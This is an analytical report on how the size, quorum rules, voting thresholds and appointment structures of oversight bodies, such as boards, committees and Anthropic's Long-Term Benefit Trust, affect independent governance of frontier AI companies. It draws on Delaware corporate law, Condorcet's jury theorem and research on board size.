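# Board size and open-meeting rules for independent oversight of frontier AI developers

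## Oversight bodies, quorums and open meetings

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An oversight body is any group with formal power to check such a company, whether a board of directors, a board committee, an outside trust or a public commission. Its size largely determines how many members must be present for it to act and how few can carry a vote. Where the law requires a body to meet in public, size also determines how many members may discuss its business in private.

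Suppose a legislature creates a three-member safety body to review AI models before release. Its staff circulate a worrying test result ten days before the next public meeting. Two members want to talk by phone that evening about whether they read the result the same way and what they should ask the company to do. Two is a majority of three, and a majority can normally act for the whole body, so the call may itself count as a meeting, depending on how the law defines one. If it does, the members must announce it in advance and let the public listen. Their alternatives are to wait ten days and discuss the result in front of the company, look for an exception that lets them close the meeting, or each consider the result alone.

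The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, noted that the federal open-meeting law presents special challenges for agencies with three members, because any substantive discussion between two of them can trigger it. Several officials told ACUS researchers that they were unsure whether members could even brainstorm together. Officials also said that they could generally get their business done.

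An open-meeting law requires a public body to announce its meetings and let the public attend, with listed exceptions. The federal law, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, requires an agency to give at least seven days' notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, of any meeting that involves enough members to act for it. The Act covers only agencies headed by a group of members, about 70 by the Administrative Conference of the United States' count. It does not bind the board of a private company. Most of the bodies that oversee AI developers are private, and their members can discuss a bad test result immediately, in pairs or all together, without telling anyone.

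### Four kinds of oversight body

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. Under it, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do, and chooses the chief executive. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose. However, experts cited in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* see wide leeway in how a company measures the public benefit.

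Anthropic's board reached seven directors, two of them co-founders, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it. OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. Google and Meta also have corporate boards, as does SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). SpaceX's recent share offering concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That probably leaves the other directors less able to check him.

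Delaware law lets a board delegate nearly all of its power to a committee of as few as one director, except the power to change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) and to act on most matters that need a stockholder vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has a safety and risk committee of two directors, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board but covers the whole company. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* lists four members after the October 2025 restructuring: Zico Kolter, who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who founded a nonprofit that researches how to align AI systems with human interests. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend every meeting of the for-profit board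 (Fortune, 2025). The committee has formal authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release. Kolter testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes that testimony as encouraging, but adds that all the members are part-time and that it has found no public evidence of staff working for them.

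An outside trust oversees a company less directly, by holding shares that let it elect directors. Anthropic has such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust). Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on its design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust, meaning that the trustees pursue a stated purpose instead of looking after particular beneficiaries. They were to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The board has since grown, and the Trust's appointees became a majority when Narasimhan joined.

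Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provided for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and five is still the intended number in the company's revised prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trustees themselves change more often. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The Trust can remove the directors it elects but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the prospectus. So a trustee who heard about a worrying test result could advise management, press the Trust's directors and eventually vote to replace them, but the company would still decide whether to hold back the model.

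The OpenAI Foundation similarly appoints directors of OpenAI Group from outside the company, but it does so through an ordinary nonprofit board. Most of that board's members also sit on the board they appoint.

The remaining kind is a commission or committee created by law, like the three-member body in the example. Its members hold public office, and the law usually fixes the number of seats. None of the Anthropic and OpenAI bodies described so far is of this kind. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did more than any other public officials to shape OpenAI's present structure, obtaining commitments from the company before they let it restructure. Each attorney general is a single official, so there is no quorum and there are no meetings among members.

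### Counting quorums and votes

A quorum is the number of members who must take part before a body can act. A bare quorum is a meeting that exactly that many members attend. Decisive votes are the fewest votes that can pass a decision at a bare quorum.

Suppose a body has n seats, needs a majority of those seats for a quorum, and decides by a majority of the members present. Write q for the quorum and d for the decisive votes, and let "floor" mean rounding down to a whole number. Then:

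q = floor(n/2) + 1

d = floor(q/2) + 1

A majority quorum on a five-seat board is 3 members, and if only 3 attend, a majority of 2 votes is decisive. If an open-meeting law applies and treats a gathering as a meeting once a quorum (q) takes part, the largest group that may talk privately is q − 1.

| Seats (n) | Quorum (q) | Decisive votes (d) | Largest private group (q − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
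| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The last column is hypothetical for the private boards at AI companies, because no open-meeting law limits their conversations. The other columns apply to any body that uses these majority rules.

Expanding a body from three seats to five does not raise the minimum number of votes needed to pass a decision. The quorum rises from two to three, but a majority of three is still two, so two members can commit a five-seat body when two others are absent, just as two can commit a three-seat body. With seven seats, the quorum is four and the minimum rises to three, because a two-to-two vote fails. With nine seats, the minimum is still three.

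Even-sized bodies offer little advantage. A body of six has the same quorum as a body of seven, the same minimum number of votes needed to decide a matter, and the same limit on how many members can confer privately. But it can have one fewer member absent before it loses its quorum, and its votes can tie when everyone attends.

A body of five can lose two members to illness and still meet, while a body of three can lose only one. Two members of a public body of five may also discuss a test result privately, because two is short of a quorum. However, from five seats upwards, the members who may lawfully talk among themselves are numerous enough to carry a decision if they all attend the meeting and only a bare quorum is present. The table compares the largest lawful private group with the number of votes needed to carry a decision at a bare quorum. At three seats the private group is one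 person and the decision takes two votes. The two numbers are equal at five and seven seats, and the private group is larger at nine.

When every seat is full and everyone attends, a decision needs a majority of all members, which is three votes on a body of five and five on a body of nine. A body's rules can also require a majority of all seats for important decisions, regardless of attendance. On a body of five, such a decision would always take three votes, but a member's absence would have the same effect as a no vote.

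### The default rule for Delaware companies

Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law sets default rules for companies that have not chosen others. A majority of the total number of directors is a quorum, and when a quorum is present, a board decision needs the votes of a majority of the directors present. Attending and abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting against.

The "total number" of directors includes empty seats. In a dispute between Applied Energetics and its former director Farley, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a three-seat board on which Farley was the only remaining director. He had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. He could not validly do either, because one director is not a majority of three.

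A company's charter (the founding document, which ranks above the bylaws) or its bylaws may require a quorum larger than a majority. Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws may also set a smaller quorum, but never less than one third of the total number of directors. With a one-third quorum, a three-seat board needs only one director present, and a nine-seat board needs three, two of whom can act for the whole board. A nonprofit corporation without stockholders can set a quorum below one third if its charter allows it. A charter may also give some directors more votes than others, in which case a majority is measured by votes rather than by number of directors. The table is therefore only a starting point, and a company's charter and bylaws determine its actual rules.

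If the default applies at Anthropic, four of its seven directors make a quorum, and three votes carry a decision when only four attend. OpenAI Group began its new structure with seven voting directors and, according to Not For Private Gain, later added two more, David Vélez and Robin Vince. If nobody has left, its default quorum has risen from four to five, and three votes still carry a decision when only five attend.

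Under section 141(c)(4), a committee's default quorum is a majority of the directors *then serving* on it, so unlike the full board's quorum, it does not count empty seats. The company can also lower this quorum, but not below one third of those serving. Expanding OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee from four members to five would leave the default quorum at three and the votes needed to decide at that quorum at two, but it would let the committee meet with two members missing instead of one.

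Directors can also act without a meeting, but section 141(f) then requires every member of the board or committee to consent in writing or electronically. Two directors on a board of seven therefore can't make a board decision by agreeing over the phone; a quorum must meet or all seven must give that consent. On a committee of two, such as Anthropic's safety and risk committee, two directors are the entire membership. Unless the company's own rules forbid it, they can discuss a test result by phone the evening it arrives and make any decision the board has delegated to them by confirming it over email. If one resigned, the other would be a quorum alone under the default rule.

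## How the number of members affects the quality of decisions

Suppose the safety body from the earlier example has to decide whether the worrying test result makes the model too dangerous to release. Any member may misread it. A larger body would have more knowledge, since it might include one member who understands biological weapons and another who understands computer security. It would also give the others a chance to outvote a member who is wrong. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much outvoting helps.

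### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. It also assumes that members' errors are statistically independent, so learning that one member is wrong gives no clue about whether another is. Financial independence from the company does not guarantee this, since members without financial ties to it can still make the same errors. If both assumptions hold, each added pair of members makes the majority more likely to be right, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

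Take members who are each right 70% of the time. On a body of three, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 counts the ways of choosing the member who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number of members n, the probability M that the majority is right is

M = the sum of C(n, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

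where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. M is 83.7% for five members, 87.4% for seven and 90.1% for nine. Going from one member to three adds 8.4 percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds only 2.7.

The chance that a majority is right also depends on the margin of the vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Opposing votes cancel, so if both answers were equally likely beforehand, a 3–2 vote on a body of five such members is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single member. A 4–1 vote is right 92.7% of the time and a 5–0 vote 98.6%. Such a body would split 3–2 on 44% of questions and agree unanimously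 on only 17%.

Condorcet's theorem treats both kinds of mistake alike, but releasing a dangerous model is probably worse than delaying a safe one. A body can guard against the worse mistake by requiring more votes to approve a release. If a committee of two, the size of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, had to agree unanimously to release a model, and each member were right 70% of the time, it would approve a dangerous model 9% of the time and hold back a safe one 51% of the time. A body of five that needed four votes to approve would make both mistakes less often, 3% and 47% of the time respectively.

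These numbers reverse if the model is released by default and the body must vote to stop it. If two members must both agree to stop a release, they would let a dangerous model through 51% of the time. For a small committee, whether the rules require a vote to release or a vote to halt can matter more than adding one or two seats.

### When every member reads the same briefing

The assumption most likely to fail is that members' votes are statistically independent, because committee members usually read the same papers. Dietrich and List (2004) analyze this case in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, the facts shape the evidence, and the evidence shapes the votes. Each juror has a better than even chance of reaching the same conclusion as an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but does not know the truth. That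 conclusion is sometimes wrong, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene.

Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence as an ideal reader would, but it cannot make up for misleading evidence. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose that one briefing in ten is misleading, and that each member of an oversight body has a 70% chance of reading a briefing as the ideal observer would. When the briefing is sound, the majority is right with probability M, as before. When it is misleading, the majority is right only if most members misread it, which happens with probability 1 − M. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.9M + 0.1(1 − M).

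| Members | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, same briefing, misleading one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 77.0% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 82.1% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

If members share a briefing that is misleading one time in ten, a majority vote can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many members there are. Five members with separate evidence do better than nine who share the briefing. Better evidence can also help more than extra seats. If the briefing were misleading only one time in twenty, five members would be right 80.3% of the time, slightly more often than seven members with the original briefing.

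A unanimous vote is also less reassuring when members share a briefing. With separate evidence, a 5–0 vote was right 98.6% of the time. With the shared briefing, if both answers were equally likely beforehand, Dietrich and List's formula gives 88.9%, and no unanimous body, however large, could pass 90%. They point out that if a criminal conviction requires more confidence than the evidence can support, even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot provide it. A rule that a company may release a model only when its oversight body is 95% confident the model is safe could run into the same limit.

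Bodies that oversee frontier AI developers have a serious problem to the extent that they rely on information from the company, because adding members does little to correct flaws in that information. If the company's tests fail to reveal a dangerous ability, every director, trustee and committee member sees the same reassuring score. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, observe that many corporate directors work part-time and rely on information from management. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are also part-time.

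An oversight body would benefit more from evidence that the company did not write. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could commission an outside audit, hire outsiders to attack the model, interview staff who manage risk, or act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Members could split the work, with one speaking to the outside testers and another to the company's engineers. However, members can make the same mistakes even if they read different documents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared concepts, methods and hypotheses among the causes that lead people to vote the same way, and five machine-learning researchers could overlook the same danger even if each ran separate tests.

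When a body's members vote the same way far more often than they would if their errors were independent, they may be sharing mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this lack of disagreement a "dissent deficit", and warn that easy questions or unequal members can also produce one. Outsiders could make this rough check on a public commission that publishes its votes. AI companies' boards do not have to publish theirs, so their members would have to do it themselves.

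When members share what they know, each votes on more evidence, but their votes also become more alike. Directors of a private AI company can phone each other as soon as a briefing arrives, which pools their knowledge quickly but lets the first caller's interpretation spread. On a three-member public body, an open-meeting law may keep members from discussing the briefing until they meet, so each has to form a view alone first. A private board could get some of this independence by asking its members to write down their views before they talk.

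### What larger groups lose

Members of a larger group have less reason to prepare, because a member's vote changes the outcome only when the others split evenly. If members are each right 70% of the time and have separate evidence, the others split evenly 42% of the time on a body of three, 26% on a body of five and 14% on a body of nine. A part-time member of a nine-seat body who skips a long test report will usually see the same result as if they had read it. Economists call this free riding, and even a small drop in each member's accuracy can outweigh the benefit of having more members. Nine members who are each right 65% of the time reach the right answer 82.8% of the time, slightly less often than five members who are each right 70% of the time.

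New members may also know less than the existing ones. Suppose a body has three members who are right 70% of the time, and the only available recruits are right 60% of the time. Adding two of them lowers the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 78.1%. The recruits would need to be right about 60.4% of the time to keep it at 78.4%. This could be a constraint for AI oversight, since few people both understand the most capable models and have no financial interest in the companies that build them.

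The distribution of skill on a board matters as well as the average. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an example based on a 1956 theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. If three jurors are right 70% of the time on average, the most accurate jury has two who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time, because the two always outvote the third. Nobody is always right about AI risk, but a three-member board with two strong experts may make better decisions than one with three moderately informed members.

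Larger boards also have less time per member. In a two-hour meeting, members of a five-person board have an average of 24 minutes each to speak, compared with about 13 on a nine-person board. Five members form 10 pairs who may need to talk between meetings, while nine members form 36. Unless the chair is well organised, a larger board will probably take longer to schedule meetings and reach decisions.

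A dominant chair can cancel most of the advantage of a larger board. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) analyses groups in which members sometimes copy an opinion leader instead of using their own judgment. A very large group is still almost sure to be right if members copy the leader with probability below d/(d + 1), where d is a member's chance of backing the right answer minus their chance of backing the wrong one. For members who are right 70% of the time, d is 0.4 and the limit is about 29%. When the leader is wrong, a member votes correctly only by declining to copy and then judging correctly, and the chance of doing both falls to one half when members copy 29% of the time. Above that limit, the majority tends to be wrong whenever the leader is.

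Suppose the chair is also right 70% of the time and the other members copy the chair half the time. The majority is then right 72.1% of the time on a body of three and 73.0% of the time on a body of either five or nine.

### Evidence from company boards

Researchers have studied the size of company boards for decades, though they have mostly measured profits and share value. In *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance* (1992), Lipton and Lorsch complained that too many American boards were failing and that directors often acted late. They argued that large boards communicate and coordinate badly, as did the economist Michael Jensen in 1993. Jensen also thought that directors on larger boards discuss managers' performance less candidly, which gives the chief executive more control. This matters for AI oversight because an oversight body may have to tell a chief executive to hold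 back a product.

Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. He measured value with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Companies with smaller boards had higher values, even after he controlled for company size, industry, growth opportunities and insiders' shareholdings. The boards had between 6 and 24 members. Most of the decline in value came between five and ten directors, with almost no further decline between ten and eighteen.

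The pattern also appeared in much smaller companies. *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells, 1998) studied 879 Finnish companies whose boards had a median of three members. Return on assets, relative to the industry median, fell as boards grew from two members to six. Managers probably owned many of these companies, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chief executives escaping the owners' control. Poor coordination could explain the decline even on boards this small, but so could the kind of person who joins. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that a growing company may add a banker to its board early on, and a banker who wants a loan repaid may oppose risky projects.

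Larger boards seem to help some companies. Coles, Daniel and Naveen's *Boards* (2008) found that Tobin's Q, a measure of company value, rose with board size in complex companies, which need more advice, and fell with it in simple ones. The number of outside directors drove the relation. Loughran, McDonald and Yang's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises their study of more than 75,000 company-years from 1995 to 2022, which measured complexity by counting 53 words such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives" in annual reports. On average, larger boards went with lower value, but the relation was positive where the complexity came from accounting, hedging or the company's organisation, and negative where it was financial.

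Loughran, McDonald and Yang suggest that small boards suit specialised, confidential matters that need close monitoring, while larger boards suit matters that need wide advice. Overseeing a frontier AI developer involves both kinds of matter. Reviewing a confidential test result looks like the first kind, but judging whether a new kind of model could help someone build a weapon needs wide advice.

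These are all correlations, and poor performance may be the cause of large boards, since a company in trouble may add directors to get help. Eisenberg and colleagues tested this in the 423 companies for which they had figures from two years earlier. Poor returns led to more departures and more appointments, but the two roughly balanced and boards did not grow. That is some evidence against reverse causation, but an unmeasured difference between companies could still explain both board size and performance.

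*Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) has the best evidence on cause and effect. Since 1976, German law has required at least 12 supervisory board members at companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 at companies with more. Most companies just above the 10,000-employee threshold have exactly 16 members, so many would probably choose fewer if they could. Between 1987 and 2016, return on assets was 2 to 3 percentage points lower at companies just above the threshold than at those just below it, and Tobin's Q was about 0.20 lower. The paper also compares companies before and after the law took effect, and finds a drop in return on assets of 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

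The samples are small, with 67 companies in the main comparison and, in the one around the law's introduction, 38 affected companies and as many matched ones. Some companies may also have kept their workforce under 10,000 to avoid a larger board, although Jenter and colleagues found no sign of it. A bigger problem in applying the results to AI developers is that they compared boards of 12 and 16 members, while the Trust has five seats and Anthropic's board has seven. The German results are therefore weak evidence about choosing between five members and nine.

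None of these researchers measured safety. An oversight body that delays a profitable model for three months may lower the company's profits because it is doing its job. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that outside directors' reputations suffer when a project fails but gain little when it succeeds, so they may reject risky projects that would be profitable on average. That caution counts against large boards with many outsiders in a study of profits, but it could be a reason to have them on a body that decides whether to release a dangerous model. Jenter and colleagues' most relevant result for AI may be that they found no evidence that larger boards replaced chief executives less often, though their estimates were imprecise.

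### Evidence from committees

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher sets the size of the group and knows the right answer. *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), by the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan, reports two experiments in which Princeton students made decisions alone and in groups of five. In one, the students had to notice when the mix of coloured balls in a computerised urn had changed. In the other, they set interest rates for a simulated economy. Groups made better decisions on average and needed no more data than individuals before acting, even when they had to be unanimous.

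In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan compared groups of four students with groups of eight. The larger groups did very slightly better, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. The small gain from size fits the jury theorem's prediction that the early members add the most, although the students all saw the same data and worked together, so their errors were not independent in Condorcet's sense. The students also had reliable data, and no company chose what to show them. The experiments measured speed by how much information a group used before acting, so a group could count as fast even if it talked for many more hours.

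In *Central Banking by Committee* (2006), the economist Anne Sibert reviewed research on small groups. She was concerned that people make less effort as a group grows, and concluded that the ideal monetary policy committee may not have many more than five members. Central bankers later find out what happened to inflation, but a safety committee that blocks a model may never learn whether the model would have caused harm. Its members therefore have fewer chances to discover who judges well and who has stopped reading the briefing papers.

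### What researchers advise for AI ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues discussed board size in their 2023 guide to designing ethics boards for AI companies. Most of the boards they list are larger than the oversight bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, had 22 members, and Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee had 20. Google's short-lived external council had eight. Some of these boards could only give advice.

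"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" recommends no fixed number of members. Larger boards can take more cases, examine them in more detail and include more diverse members, but companies may struggle to find enough qualified people. Members of smaller boards can discuss cases and reach consensus more easily and get to know one another better, but a single member's conflict of interest does more damage. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests adding members as the workload grows. This advice is based on reasoning, and the paper does not test whether ethics boards of different sizes make better decisions.

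The workload rule suits Meta's board better than a body that reviews frontier models, because a board can divide a large number of disputes over posts among its members. A frontier AI developer makes far fewer major release decisions, and each may require every voting member to understand the same long, technical file. More members could still help if they investigated different parts of the file, or if a larger body left releases to a small committee, an arrangement that Schuett and colleagues also describe. A larger body loses most of its benefit if all its members read the company's summary and then vote.

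## Independence: who appoints the members and how many votes control the body

An oversight body is fully independent of a company when its members have no financial ties to it and the company cannot appoint them, remove them, or control what information they receive. A body can meet some of these conditions without the others. For example, its members may own no shares in the company but be appointed by its managers.

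### Money, appointment, removal and information

The trustees of Anthropic's Trust own no Anthropic shares, and the company pays them only for their time and service, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, held about 245 million shares in September 2026, counting some options, according to Financial Express. These were worth $17 billion to $19 billion at the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic proposed in November, a price range reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, but the remaining fifth of Amodei's stake would still be worth more than $3 billion. He may be entirely sincere about safety, but unlike a trustee, he could lose a great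 deal of money by holding back a model.

The trustees are somewhat less independent in how they are chosen. Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, so Anthropic can argue for or against a candidate. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), raises the opposite concern, arguing that self-appointed people at both Anthropic and OpenAI can decide how much of the investors' profit to give up for humanity's benefit.

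The power to remove directors can matter more than the power to appoint them, because a director may stop caring who chose them but still want to keep the seat. The chief executive cannot dismiss the directors the Trust elects, but the Trust can vote them out, so they depend on the trustees to keep their seats.

OpenAI's board in 2023 had most of these protections but did not control what information it received. The outside directors owned no equity in the company, and its managers could not dismiss them. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors have testified that the chief executive, Sam Altman, misled them. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A company's own safety engineers, by contrast, see a worrying test result before any director does, but managers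 hire them, pay them and can fire them.

### What extra seats add

A company must win over more members to control a larger body. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 20% chance of siding with the company whatever the evidence shows, independently of the others. The company would then have a majority 10.4% of the time on a three-member body, 5.8% with five members, 3.3% with seven and 2.0% with nine.

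Members' loyalties are usually connected, because the same person often appoints several of them. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the company controls whoever makes the appointments, and so gets a friend in every seat. The company would then have a majority 19.4% of the time with three members, 15.2% with five and 11.8% with nine. Adding more seats could never bring the figure below 10%.

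Adding seats does more for independence when different people appoint the members. If each member has a different appointer, the company has to influence two appointers to get a majority on a three-member body and three on a five-member body. Two groups, the Trust and the co-founders, choose most of Anthropic's directors, while the OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI Group's.

A larger body can also staff its committees without relying on the same few people. On a five-member body, two committees of three must share a member, but a nine-member body can fill three such committees with no overlap. Anthropic's board has seven seats, two of which belong to co-founders. Nasdaq requires a listed company to have at least three independent directors on its audit committee, after a phase-in period for new listings, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members. The two committees could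 therefore use all five directors who are not co-founders. If one of those five left or failed Nasdaq's independence test, somebody would have to serve on both.

Whoever can add and fill seats on an oversight body can take control of it. If three of five members are willing to oppose the company, the company can use this power to put them in the minority by creating and filling two more seats, without dismissing anyone. A rule that fixes the number of seats, or gives an outside appointer a fixed share of them, prevents this.

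### Two sympathisers on a body of five

Suppose two members of a five-seat body always side with the company, and the other three want to stop it from releasing a model. If everyone attends, the three win. If only a quorum of three attends and a majority of those present is enough, two votes decide the matter, so the result depends on who is missing. The table compares this rule with one that requires a majority of all seats, which is always three votes.

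| Who is absent | Majority of members present | Majority of all five seats |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Opponents win 3–2 | Opponents win |
| One opponent | 2–2, so nothing passes | Nothing passes |
| Two opponents | Sympathisers win 2–1 | Nothing passes |
| One sympathiser | Opponents win 3–1 | Opponents win |
| Both sympathisers | Opponents win 3–0 | Opponents win |
| One of each | Opponents win 2–1 | Nothing passes |

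Two of the five members can be absent in ten ways, and in three of these both absentees are opponents. If absences are random, the sympathisers therefore control 30% of the meetings held at a bare quorum. Absences may not be random, though, because a chair who sided with the company could call a meeting while two of the opponents were on a plane. A private board would not have to announce that meeting to the public. Delaware law lets directors join by phone or video, which should make absences less common.

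Requiring a majority of all seats stops two sympathisers from passing anything alone, but it also produces more deadlocks, and one opponent's absence is enough to cause one. A deadlock blocks a release that needs the body's approval, but allows a release that goes ahead unless the body votes to halt it.

A body could therefore require a majority of all seats to approve a release but only a majority of members present to halt one. The two sympathisers could then never approve a release by themselves, and the opponents could still halt one by 2–1 when a member from each side was away.

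Adding seats also solves part of the problem. On a seven-seat body with a bare quorum, it takes three votes to win, so two sympathisers could force a tie but not win. Changing the voting rule is probably easier than finding two more qualified people with no stake in the company.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock on which control of the company depends. Anthropic filed it in October 2026 and amended it in November without changing the voting structure.

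| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% on general stockholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The Trust's share allows it to elect and remove the Class T directors, but carries no economic rights and generally no vote on other matters. Class T directors hold a majority of the board's authorised seats, so on a board of seven the Trust chooses four. Because the rule requires a majority, the founders could not put the Trust's directors in the minority by adding seats. If the five trustees decide by a simple majority, three of them can choose most of the board.

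The founders' 50.1% covers the election of the other three directors and the matters that stockholders in general vote on, but not the election of the Class T directors. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the percentage stays fixed even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares to raise money.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the 50.1%, so any four of them normally decide. Some decisions need more than four. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share generally follows the Class A holders' vote, provided enough of those holders took part. Dario Amodei therefore cannot use the 50.1% alone. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is also one of the seven, so he may need to persuade only two founders outside his family.

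The Trust's four directors can outvote the other three, and since a board chooses the chief executive, they could in principle replace Amodei. But certain decisions need a supermajority of the board, according to Gioino, and if that meant two thirds, five of the seven directors would have to agree. A vacancy can also remove the Trust's majority. When Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the Trust had elected, left the board in May 2026, three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by the stockholders remained. Until someone filled his seat, the Trust's three directors could not pass anything without another director's vote, or make a quorum by themselves under Delaware's default rule.

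The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Libnanews reports that a 450-day transition then begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it. The Trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and Class A holders would elect the rest.

#### Who can overrule the Trust

The Trust's power also depends on whether others can take it away. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its filing, Gioino described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors terminate the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. After reading the published filing, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That might be one reason employees have a class of stock that votes only on limited matters.

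If Mowshowitz is right, the people the Trust is supposed to check can overrule it when enough of them agree. Some of Anthropic's thousands of employees would probably defend the Trust. But employees also own shares, and their interests may be closest to the founders' when a safety decision is expensive.

Critics had doubted the Trust's power for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from 2024, pointed out that the Trust's job was to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and argued that its legal terms could easily leave it without practical power even if nobody had intended that. A later critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. Mowshowitz criticizes the trustees themselves as better suited to good governance than to AI safety. Bernanke's appointment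 fits that description, since Daniela Amodei welcomed him for his knowledge of how economies react to disruption.

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while allowing investors to make a profit. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits, whereas Anthropic's must balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, investors and customers worried that the same could happen at Anthropic, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not.

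Jesse Fried, the senior author of the Harvard paper, defends the kill switch for a similar reason. He told Gioino that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will back off before a conflict becomes destructive. He cites the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, then overrode the board in 2022 and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

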